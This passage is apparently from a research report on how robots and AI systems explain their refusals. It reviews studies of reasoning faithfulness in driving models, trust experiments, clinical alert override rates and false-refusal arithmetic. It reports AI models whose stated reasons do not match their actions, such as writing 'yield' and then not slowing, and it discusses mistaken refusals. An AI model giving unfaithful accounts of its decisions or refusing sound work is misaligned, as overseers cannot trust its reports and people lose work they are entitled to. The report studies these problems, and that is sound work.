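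The longest of these pauses happened because the software could not construct its limits at all. Liu and colleagues confirmed this afterwards by running the recorded arm positions through the same geometry code, which reproduced the failure. The panel's only state for these pauses is "waiting", and an operator who saw that word beside the name of the nearest object could easily have concluded that the tool was too close to the switch.

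The displayed gap is also measured in a model that the robot builds once, before it starts moving. In a simulated version of the task, the control panel was rotated by 5° and the model was not updated. The robot went through every phase of the task but never pressed the button. A gap that looks precise on the display can therefore be measured to where the equipment used to be.

### Filters with no rule to name

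Every limit on the humanoid is a distance or a speed that somebody wrote down, but some hazards are hard to describe this way. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that prevents a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. People can recognise a spill at a glance, but it would be very hard to write a rule covering every combination of grip, speed and angle that leads to one.

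Their filter learns a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how an action will change them. A classifier trained on images of safe and failed states then gives each z a score, ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure. From this the filter estimates whether a spill is still avoidable:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any available action can reach }

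where z′ is the predicted next state. If V is negative, the robot either has spilled the sweets or will do so whatever it does next. The filter takes over from the operator when the score reaches zero. In the tests it let operators grasp, move and pull the bag freely, and corrected the motions that would have led to a spill.

The robot could truthfully tell the operator "I expect a spill", because people chose that label. It could not give a limit and a measurement, like the crate's 25 and 34 kg, because the filter contains neither. The score also doesn't indicate whether the operator should pull more slowly or hold the bag somewhere else. The program could perhaps find out by trying slower pulls in the world model and reporting one that keeps the score positive, but that explanation would be only as reliable as the model's predictions. A robot with a separate classifier for each hazard could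 at least report which one had stopped it, while a robot with a single classifier trained on every kind of failure could not.

### Do stated reasons match behaviour?

A robot that runs on a language model can always produce a reason, usually a fluent one. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves the robot's performance and "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so if a robot drives better after writing out its reasoning, that doesn't show that the reasoning explains its driving.

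Foutter and colleagues edited 66 real driving scenes to add hazards such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, and used them to test Alpamayo-1.5, an open driving model that writes its reasoning before it plots a path. The reasoning was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and the path in 15.4%, but the two matched in only 4.6%, or roughly three of the ten or so scenes in which the path was appropriate. In one scene with a cyclist, the model wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing down. Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a rough indication, not a measure of driving skill, because the edited images were unlike anything in the model's training and another AI model judged the results.

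They also trained a critic to detect mismatches and used it to reward better reasoning. On about 20,000 ordinary scenes from Germany, a model trained to predict paths accurately produced outputs that were consistent at every step, from the camera image through the justification to the path, 43.4% of the time. The model trained with the critic did so 61.4% of the time, though its predicted paths were slightly less accurate. Foutter and colleagues point out that even complete consistency would not prove faithfulness, because a model can choose its path in some other way and still write a justification that fits.

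Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions by removing or replacing that reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning barely changed the plans of driving models, while removing data about the vehicle and its navigation made the plans much worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning with texts that called for contradictory behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. The path of another model, OpenREAD, stayed the same whenever it had the camera images. They ran this test on a single scene, so it shows that reasoning can be disconnected from action, but not how often this happens.

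The main part of CausalDriveBench tests whether models can identify causes. It classes visible objects as active, dormant or distractors. For a car crossing a junction, a green light is active because it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian on the kerb is dormant because the car would have to react only if the pedestrian stepped out, and a parked van is a distractor. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the causal questions correctly, and four scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Models specialised for driving tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes. Models' scores on these questions barely correlated with the accuracy of their driving paths.

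A robot with this weakness would tend to attribute its stop to whatever is most noticeable. For example, if a drifting load sensor stops a warehouse robot while somebody is walking past, the robot would probably report, incorrectly, that it stopped because a person was nearby.

Some evidence from language models that answer in text supports the other side. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated up to five separate chains of reasoning for each request, and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain were much more alike in whether they refused than answers to the same request from different chains. So the reasoning influenced the refusal, and whether the models would refuse was not always fixed before they began to write.

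Reasoning can influence a decision without explaining it. For some requests, one of the models refused or complied depending on the opening sentence of its reasoning, even when the alternative openings meant nearly the same thing. A small difference in phrasing caused the decision, but a person reading the reasoning would look for the cause in its argument. The results may also not apply to robots. A text model's answer follows directly from its reasoning, whereas a driving model can plot a path from the camera images without using what it has written.

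The gap can widen further when a robot's reasoning lags behind its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's actions depend on its reasoning by making the model act after only some of the reasoning steps. The dependence was generally lower in a faster version where the two were not synchronized. In that version, the text on the robot's display might describe a moment that had already passed.

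### Testing a reason by removing it

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to supply the missing information it cites. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open language models. Each model chose among several candidates and explained what a rejected one lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with that information to the rejected candidate's profile and asked again.

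About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. In one set of three models, adding a fact that was missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The same comparison was inconclusive with three other models, and with six candidates instead of four. The most robust finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when Rastogi put it in the profile that the model had criticised than in one it hadn't mentioned. So if a model changes its choice after somebody fixes the stated problem, that doesn't prove the problem was the reason.

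An engineer could test a robot in the same way. If it refuses a crate as too heavy, the engineer could remove 9 kg and ask again, then, in a separate trial, make an irrelevant change, such as turning the crate round. If the robot accepts the crate both times, weight probably wasn't the reason. If it still refuses the lighter crate, the stated reason may be false or there may be a second constraint, like the closed aisle, so the engineer also needs to try combinations of changes.

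### Recording the reason or composing it later

The methods for planners and filters get the reason from the component that enforces the constraint. A load check, for example, can record the limit, the measured weight and the time when it blocks a lift. Alternatively, a language model can generate an explanation afterwards from a camera image of the scene. If the lift was blocked because the crate was too heavy, but the image also shows a barrier across the aisle, the model might well cite the barrier, because the barrier is visible and the weight isn't.

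CausalDriveBench gives a rough idea of how reliable such explanations are. To build it, Chembu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, use images and position data to identify which objects were influencing a car. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 results, and most corrections changed an object's causal status, usually because it had no influence. The prompts may have caused some of the errors, and newer models may do better. But the model was an outside observer, and even a better one would have to guess at anything the cameras didn't capture.

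The reasons language models give for refusing also vary by model. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. The models may have had different grounds for refusing, or they may have learned different habits of phrasing in training.

A recorded reason has weaknesses too. Many programs run their checks in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, so the record would contain the crate's weight and nothing about the aisle. A program can easily avoid this by running every check before reporting. The record will also be wrong if the sensors are wrong. Even a correct entry, such as "row 31 active", can mean nothing to a supervisor.

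A language model can help with that last problem if it only does the wording. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, a planner computes the conflicts and a language model translates questions and answers. In their study, 66 people used this version and 65 used fixed menus and templates. People found the language model more helpful, but the plans they made scored about the same, at 20.8 and 20.5 points out of 27. In a manual check of 100 questions, the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the computed reasons were accurate, so the summaries could still have contained errors. For a refusal that includes a number, a simple program could compare the constraint and figures in the message with the record and block any message that doesn't match.

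None of this works when a single trained model turns images straight into movement, because no component enforces a separate constraint and there is nothing specific to record. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the mismatch between such a model's written plan and the physical result of its actions as a "faithfulness gap". An engineer can narrow down the cause afterwards by editing the recorded images and running the model again, for example with the bystander removed. During the refusal itself, the robot should present any reason it composes as a guess. (People may find the guess convincing even if they can't check it, which is a problem of trust.)

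A message can accurately include what to do next even when the cause of the stop is unknown. During the humanoid's minute-long pause, the software had recorded that its geometry check was failing, and the operator could have ended the pause by pressing a button. The message "Waiting: position check failed, request manual return" would have been accurate without naming any safety limit.

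## Whether a stated reason raises trust, and whether the trust is deserved

People may disbelieve a true reason or believe a false one. Most experiments on explanations measure how much people say they trust the machine. Fewer record what people do next, and very few test whether an explanation helps them tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one, as the supervisor with the crate needs to do.

### The firefighting game

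Webb and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a refused physical request. In a computer game lasting about 20 minutes, 38 players searched a burning building with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come immediately to a fire that needed them both because it was helping another character leave the building, out of the player's sight.

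Half the players read only "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot couldn't come right now because it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions the robot returned after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same. A pop-up question asked players at intervals to rate their trust in the robot from 1 to 10. The averages were:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
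|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Players who read the reason regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. The gap at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

The reason did little to soften the initial drop. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a rejection first and weigh the reason for it later. Alternatively, players may have had no evidence for the reason until the robot came back, since a robot rescuing somebody looks the same for the first 30 seconds as one making an excuse. When it returned, players who had read the reason could see that its behaviour fitted it. On either account, a designer who surveyed people straight after a refusal would miss most of the benefit.

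### Other differences between the two messages

Besides giving a reason, the longer message implied, with the words "right now" and "first", that the robot would come later, and it did. A third group reading "I'm busy, but I'll come soon" would have shown how much of the recovery came from that implied promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews work on how robots recover from failures, reports that trust drops more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. So if the robot had never come back, the longer message might have left players angrier than "I'm busy" did.

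The reason was also an admirable competing duty, and few people would resent a robot for rescuing somebody. The game can't show how people would react to a less sympathetic reason, such as a robot declining to lift a crate because the load might wear out its joints. Some of the difference may also come from tone, since "I'm busy" is rather curt.

A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gave a weaker result. Scores fell by 6.35 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.79 with the reason. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047 against p = 0.090), but that doesn't establish a difference between the two falls, which are about half a point apart. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose with the reason and fell without it. That makes sense if the refusal mainly made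 players doubt the robot's commitment, although these were only two of the questionnaire's many items.

The experiment measured stated trust and no behaviour. Players needed the robot for the shared fires whether they trusted it or not. It would be convenient if ratings predicted behaviour, but they often do so badly. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed three experiments in which a robot gave people recommendations. In two of them, a questionnaire about people's general willingness to trust did not predict how often they followed the robot. In the third, people with higher scores followed it less. Whether somebody followed the robot's first recommendation was a better predictor. (Webb and colleagues asked about trust in one particular robot, which may predict behaviour better than a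 general disposition does.)

The robot's reason was true, so in that sense the extra trust was deserved. But players could not see the evacuation, so they would presumably have given the same ratings to a robot that made it up.

### What the robot blames

A robot that departs from an instruction can blame its surroundings, its own limitations or its priorities. Bai and Chen (2024), in *Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations*, compared such explanations in a navigation task where the robot deviated from the person's instructions. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, blaming external factors repaired trust best, and citing a lack of integrity repaired it least. If that carries over to the warehouse, "the aisle is closed" would repair trust better than "I put another job ahead of yours".

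Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, examined the difference between a limitation and a priority more closely. In a simulated military mission, 44 students followed a partner, either a robot or a human soldier, whose job was to guide them around explosives. An explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student played two missions and heard one explanation in each. They rated the partner's ability and its benevolence, meaning its concern for their interests, from 1 to 5:

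| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Chose speed | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose speed | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Students' view of the partner's intentions recovered when they heard that a weak sensor was to blame, but got worse when they heard that the partner had knowingly put them at risk. They reacted to the robot and the human in much the same way. Every student heard some explanation, so part of the recovery could be due to time passing, but that can't account for the different effects of the explanations.

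The explanation made the students' trust more accurate by lowering it, because a partner that trades somebody's safety for speed deserves less trust from that person. The drop in benevolence looks like a failure only if the aim is to restore trust. In most safety refusals, the robot does the opposite and gives up speed to protect someone, which people may well forgive more easily.

Other research doesn't support a simple rule that robots should blame outside causes. WSM-Aware HRI cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame improved trust more than denials did, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* collected 743 observations of people's reactions to robots that blamed themselves, blamed something else, denied the failure or made no attempt to repair trust. It concludes that theories about where people place blame explain only part of the results.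 *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) found that stated trust recovered better after explanations that emphasised honesty.

These findings are all about ratings, which are a bad basis for choosing which constraint to cite. When a load limit and a closed aisle both stop a robot from moving the crate, the robot might get a better rating by mentioning only the aisle.

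### "I think I know the best way"

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a reason with no checkable content. In an online task, 151 people and a robot had to carry a table out of a room. The better way was for the robot to face the door, because its forward sensor could then see the exit. The instructions nudged people towards turning the table the other way, and the robot resisted. Nikolaidis and colleagues recorded how many people switched to the robot's way:

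- 60% when the robot used only its movements.
- 79% when it could add "I think I know the best way of doing the task."
- 100% when it could add "Let's rotate the table clockwise."

The difference between 60% and 79% was not statistically significant. Trust ratings for the robot that gave commands were equivalent to those for the silent one, but Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show the same for the robot that claimed to know best. Several participants doubted that claim in their comments, and one wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers removed "I think" to make the claim more confident. 90% switched, but the increase was again not statistically significant, and some people still disbelieved the robot.

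This study measured behaviour as well as trust, and switching was the correct decision because the robot's way was better. The study gives the second view some support, since a short instruction worked better than a reason. But the reason was very poor. The robot could have said that its sensor needed to face the door, which was true and easy to understand. Some people who received only the command worked this out themselves, and one commented that "it wanted to see the doorway". Nobody tested a robot that gave this reason, so the experiment is evidence against asking people to take a machine's word, but not against giving exact reasons.

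Everyone followed the command, which is also a little worrying. The robot never asked for the worse way in the main experiment, so we don't know how many people would have followed a bad command. A supervisor who always obeys "leave the crate" will also obey when the load sensor is broken.

### Empty reasons

Giving a reason can make people more likely to agree to a request even when the reason tells them nothing new. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let her go first. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) summarize the results in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. When she asked to copy five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

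Researchers call an empty reason "placebic", after the placebo. "I can't lift this because of a lifting restriction" would be an example, and "safety limit" is not much better. But in the original study, the effect disappeared when the researcher made a larger request, to copy 20 pages. Only 24% agreed when given an empty reason, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed when given a real one. A refusal that takes ten minutes of a supervisor's time is probably more like the larger request.

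Eiband and colleagues tested how explanations affect trust in software. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although salad was her least favourite food. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones (for example, that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm") and ten saw real ones. Stated trust was about as high with empty explanations as with real ones, and generally lower with none. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

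The groups were so small that a split as uneven as four against none would turn up about 9% of the time even if explanations made no difference. The supposedly empty text also promised the "best result" from the recommended meal. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result, so they may have been responding to the promise. The study measured trust and behaviour, but it couldn't measure whether decisions were correct, since there is no right answer about whether to serve a salad to someone who dislikes it.

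Other experiments suggest that the effect is less dependable with machines. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which empty explanations raised trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but bogus explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs, but someone looking at a sealed crate may have no intuition about its weight.

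An explanation's content matters more when researchers test what people have learned. Beyond Satisfaction builds on work with chess puzzles, in which people did significantly better on tests after explanations with information they could act on than after empty ones. A robot that gives the crate's weight might get the same trust score as one that cites a "safety limit", but the first robot's supervisor would be better prepared for the next crate.

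### When a car hands back control

Cars that drive themselves under some conditions can decline to continue and ask the driver to take over. This report treats that request as a refusal, though here the person has to act immediately. Drivers can often check the reason by looking at the road, whereas the players in the firefighting game could not check it.

In a simulator study with 23 participants, *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* found that drivers preferred advance notice and a spoken explanation to an ordinary handover. However, people can prefer a message that doesn't help them drive.

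In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment with 225 participants. They tested eight ways of presenting information with a takeover request against a version without it. People's own ratings were higher with the information, but abstract information did not improve their objective awareness of the situation. The participants were watching a monitor, and the experiment did not measure how safely anyone took the wheel.

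Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2015 study by Jeamin Koo and colleagues about a car that acts for itself. People drove poorly when the car's messages described only what it was doing, such as braking, and better when the messages gave the reason, such as "There is an obstacle ahead". This result about behaviour favours naming the constraint. The reason probably helps partly because it directs the driver's eyes to something they can see and need to deal with.

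### Higher trust and better decisions

A reason can increase how often people accept refusals without helping them spot the mistaken ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot makes 100 refusals, of which 80 are correct and 20 are mistaken. A supervisor who gets no reason accepts 60% of each. A persuasive reason that nobody can check raises this to 90% of each. With a reason the supervisor can check, they accept 90% of the correct refusals but only 30% of the mistaken ones. A right decision means accepting a correct refusal or rejecting a mistaken one:

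| Message | Refusals accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60 | 56 |
| Persuasive reason | 90 | 74 |
| Checkable reason | 78 | 86 |

A company that chose between reasons by counting accepted refusals would pick the persuasive one, although the checkable one leads to better decisions. The persuasive reason works better than no reason here only because the robot is usually right. If its load sensor drifts until half the refusals are mistaken, the supervisor makes 50 right decisions with the persuasive reason, 50 with no reason and 80 with the checkable one.

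An experiment suggests that this kind of undeserved trust occurs. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. That explanation raised their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

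In the warehouse, a supervisor might see the robot refuse a light crate and learn that vibration sometimes disturbs its scale. This could keep the supervisor from giving up on a robot that is usually right, but it could also lead the supervisor to keep excusing a robot whose scale has failed. The explanation would be more useful if it specified when the mistakes happen, for example only while the conveyor is running. The supervisor could then distrust the robot at those times and rely on it otherwise.

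Explanations don't always raise trust, even on questionnaires. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports higher stated trust in an optimisation tool when it gave explanations, whether as rules, pictures or text. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations didn't raise trust in any of its classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and lowered it in the best one. It also recorded whether people changed their own answers after seeing the classifier's. None of the explanations persuaded people to trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. People can evidently recognise a machine that unreliable, so misplaced trust is probably a bigger danger with one that is right often enough to seem dependable, like the robot with the drifting sensor.

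Research on AI advice has found the same gap between acceptance and accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect AI recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI. The paper's own experiments tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not improve judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, judges estimated how far off each forecast was, and were right 41.7% of the time with the underlying data alone and 39.2% when they also had the explanation. Across the experiments, explanations raised judges' confidence, and filler text had the same effect. When the inputs were abnormal, the explanations appeared to make judges less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable.

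These experiments used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges in place of human readers. The results apply better to a warehouse where a second AI system reviews the robot's refusals than to one where a human supervisor does. Both models are also old by now, and newer ones may be less swayed by a stated reason.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) shows that explanations can also help people trust the right answer. Its participants compared pairs of AI answers, one of which was more reliable. They chose the reliable answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 cases without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. This is close to a direct measure of deserved trust, though even with explanations people missed the better answer 45% of the time. The explanations included information about the answer's sources and how well they supported it. One participant complained that "without citations"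 the numbers in an answer could not be verified. People who knew nothing about the subject and could not easily judge the answers sometimes trusted both equally.

A supervisor can check the weight of a crate more easily than most facts in a chatbot's answer, by reading the label or using a warehouse scale. A robot that measures something less familiar, such as the force on its own wrist, would need to give the supervisor another way to check the reading. Otherwise the supervisor has to take a precise figure on faith, as much as they would the statement "I think I know the best way".

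## Whether explanations still work when refusals are frequent

The first time a robot gives a good reason for refusing, a supervisor may go and read the label on the crate. By the twentieth refusal of the shift, the supervisor may press the override button before the robot has finished speaking. Most experiments on explanations involve one refusal, or a few in unrelated stories, so they can't show how long the benefit of giving a reason lasts.

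A chat experiment run in February 2026 comes closer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with an AI system's reply to every one. Some replies were correct and some were deliberately false. For four of the five groups, 2 or 4 of the 18 replies were refusals (11% or 22%). Half of these groups read only that the system was unable to answer. The other half also read that it had not found enough relevant information, or that it had found conflicting information. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and the averages for refusals were:

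| Refusals | No reason | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped a good deal when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the gain was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant (p = 0.111). Nahar and colleagues tested the difference between these two effects directly, and it was significant (p = 0.001). Bare refusals scored the same at both rates, but so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly have scored lower.

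Repetition may explain part of the result. People who got two refusals saw each of the two stock reasons once, while people who got four saw each twice. A robot that cites a 34 kg crate in one refusal and a closed aisle in the next would repeat itself less, so its reasons might lose their effect more slowly. Still, after the session, people who had received reasons viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, and this effect did not differ significantly between the two refusal rates.

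The experiment did not closely resemble warehouse work. Participants had nothing at stake and could not override a refusal, and neither reason gave them anything to check or fix. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a supervisor would heed a refusal.

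### Where "49 to 96%" comes from

Hospital software has years of records of people who face refusals every day and can override them. The figure researchers quote most often is that clinicians override 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, attribute it to a study by Phansalkar and colleagues and apply it to drug interaction alerts.

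The range of 49% to 96% comes from a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and three colleagues, reprinted as a chapter of her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). The review found 17 papers, of which nine gave override rates, so the range describes a handful of systems from more than twenty years ago. It also covers more than interaction alerts. Both ends come from Boston. The 49% is the lowest rate for allergy alerts at a teaching hospital, where the rate rose to 73% over five years, and the 96% is for medium-severity interaction alerts in primary care. Some results fell below the range, including 27% for serious overdose alerts at one hospital.

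Newer override rates are no better. During 2023, clinicians at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at another large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions (*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*).

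A few rules often cause many of the alerts and overrides. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner set off half of those "very severe" alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. A warehouse that logged its robot's refusals by constraint might well find the same pattern, and could fix the worst constraint first.

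### Were the overrides justified?

Van der Sijs defines alert fatigue as a mental state in which alerts take so much time and energy that people override relevant ones along with irrelevant ones. People may also override alerts because the alerts are wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of whether alert overrides were appropriate. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but the criteria differed from study to study, which probably accounts for some of the spread.

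A high share of appropriate overrides is weak evidence that clinicians are using good judgement. If 80% of alerts are wrong and clinicians override them at random, 80% of their overrides will be appropriate. To detect good judgement, researchers also need to know how often clinicians override correct alerts.

The reasons clinicians enter for overriding alerts are not fully reliable either. "Will monitor" was among the most common in Poly and colleagues' review. Van der Sijs looked at 168 patients whose doctors had overridden an alert about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and found that only 33% had an electrocardiogram, the appropriate precaution, within a month. Doctors at Masud and colleagues' hospital admitted to picking a meaningless reason, such as the default, to get past an alert they expected to be false.

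Other overrides had sound reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert showed what had triggered it, linked to the guidelines and offered a ready-made order for a specific drug. It recommended an action instead of blocking one, but doctors had to respond before they could go on. They overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible because a single reading can be misleading. Others wrote that the patient's readings at home were excellent, or that the patient had once had a dangerous reaction to the drug.

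The alert also appeared too early, as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart. One doctor asked for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". A supervisor would feel much the same about a robot that objected to moving a crate before anyone had decided where it should go.

Despite the overrides, the alert changed what doctors did. Doctors who could see it took the recommended kind of action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% where the software recorded the alert without showing it. Many dismissed the alert but later placed a similar order themselves. An override rate can therefore understate how much a message influences people. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* also reports better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Most of those studies were of poor quality, though, and the more rigorous randomised trials found a benefit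 less often, in 8 of 13 compared with 50 of the other 56 studies.

### Changing what the alert says

Making alerts less vague by adding the patient's own data did not reduce high-risk patients' exposure to dangerous drug combinations in a six-month randomised trial of 1,029 outpatient physicians. Horn and Hansten discuss the trial in *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients*. The alerts concerned drug pairs that can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels. Half the physicians saw ordinary alerts, and the others also saw the patient's latest potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). The same rules triggered the alerts in both groups, so the trial isolated the effect of content.

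This result counts against the first view, because a potassium reading is the medical equivalent of "this crate weighs 34 kg". But this was one trial, and it added the data to an alert that physicians may already have learned to dismiss.

Van der Sijs tried a label that stated how serious each drug interaction was, and overrides rose from 10.8 to 12.8 per 100 drug orders. They rose by 24.8% for medium-level alerts, 12.3% for low-level ones and 6.2% for the most serious, so the label may have helped doctors distinguish serious alerts from minor ones a little. But the hospital's software did not record the alerts that doctors obeyed, so the increase could mean either that doctors dismissed a larger share of alerts or that more of their orders triggered one. Of the 42 doctors who answered a question about the label, 62% found it useful.

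Ranking alerts by severity appears far more effective in a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, summarised in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34% at the one that didn't. A rate of exactly 100% is suspicious, and the most likely explanation is that the ranked system gave clinicians no way to dismiss its most severe alerts. If so, the figure shows the effect of a hard stop rather than of a severity label. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

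Another study by van der Sijs shows that a message can contain the right information and still fail. Some drugs interfere with each other only when a patient takes them close together, so the alert specifies a gap between them, generally of two to four hours. At her hospital, doctors had to scroll down to find the gap. If they re-entered the order with the correct times, the same alert reappeared because the software did not check the times. The robot's equivalent would be to keep refusing a crate after the supervisor had removed 9 kg.

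A table of the required gaps did help. The pharmacy gave it to the wards along with some teaching, and wrongly timed doses fell from 56.4% to 36.2%. The rate was still 38.9% two years later. Doctors still prescribed most of the combinations incorrectly, but nurses corrected many of the times, and many wards still had the table on the wall of the medication room. A later attempt without a new table barely changed the rate (46.7% before and 45.2% after), but it also involved less teaching, so the earlier improvement can't be attributed to the table alone.

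### Is it the number of alerts?

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found no significant correlation between the number of alerts a physician saw and the share they overrode. If alert fatigue were causing overrides, physicians who saw more alerts should have overridden a larger share. Physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day and overrode 95.1% of those about drug interactions. Bryant and colleagues conclude that fatigue doesn't seem to contribute. A correlation is hard to detect when nearly all alerts are overridden, but the low number of alerts is consistent with their conclusion.

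Reducing the number of alerts can improve acceptance. Ye and Bronstein describe a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign removed three quarters of the alerts, and acceptance improved. The redesign used more selective criteria, so the remaining alerts were presumably also more often right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a consistent result from primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, where clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained.

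"Too many refusals" can mean too many overall or too many mistaken ones. Twenty refusals in a shift take up a supervisor's time even if they are all correct. If they are mistaken, the supervisor also learns that refusals are usually wrong.

### One right refusal in six

Even a fairly accurate robot can be wrong in most of its refusals, because unsafe commands are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are unsafe and the robot catches 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. If it also refuses 5% of the 990 safe commands, that adds 49.5 unwarranted refusals. The share of refusals that are right is

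9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

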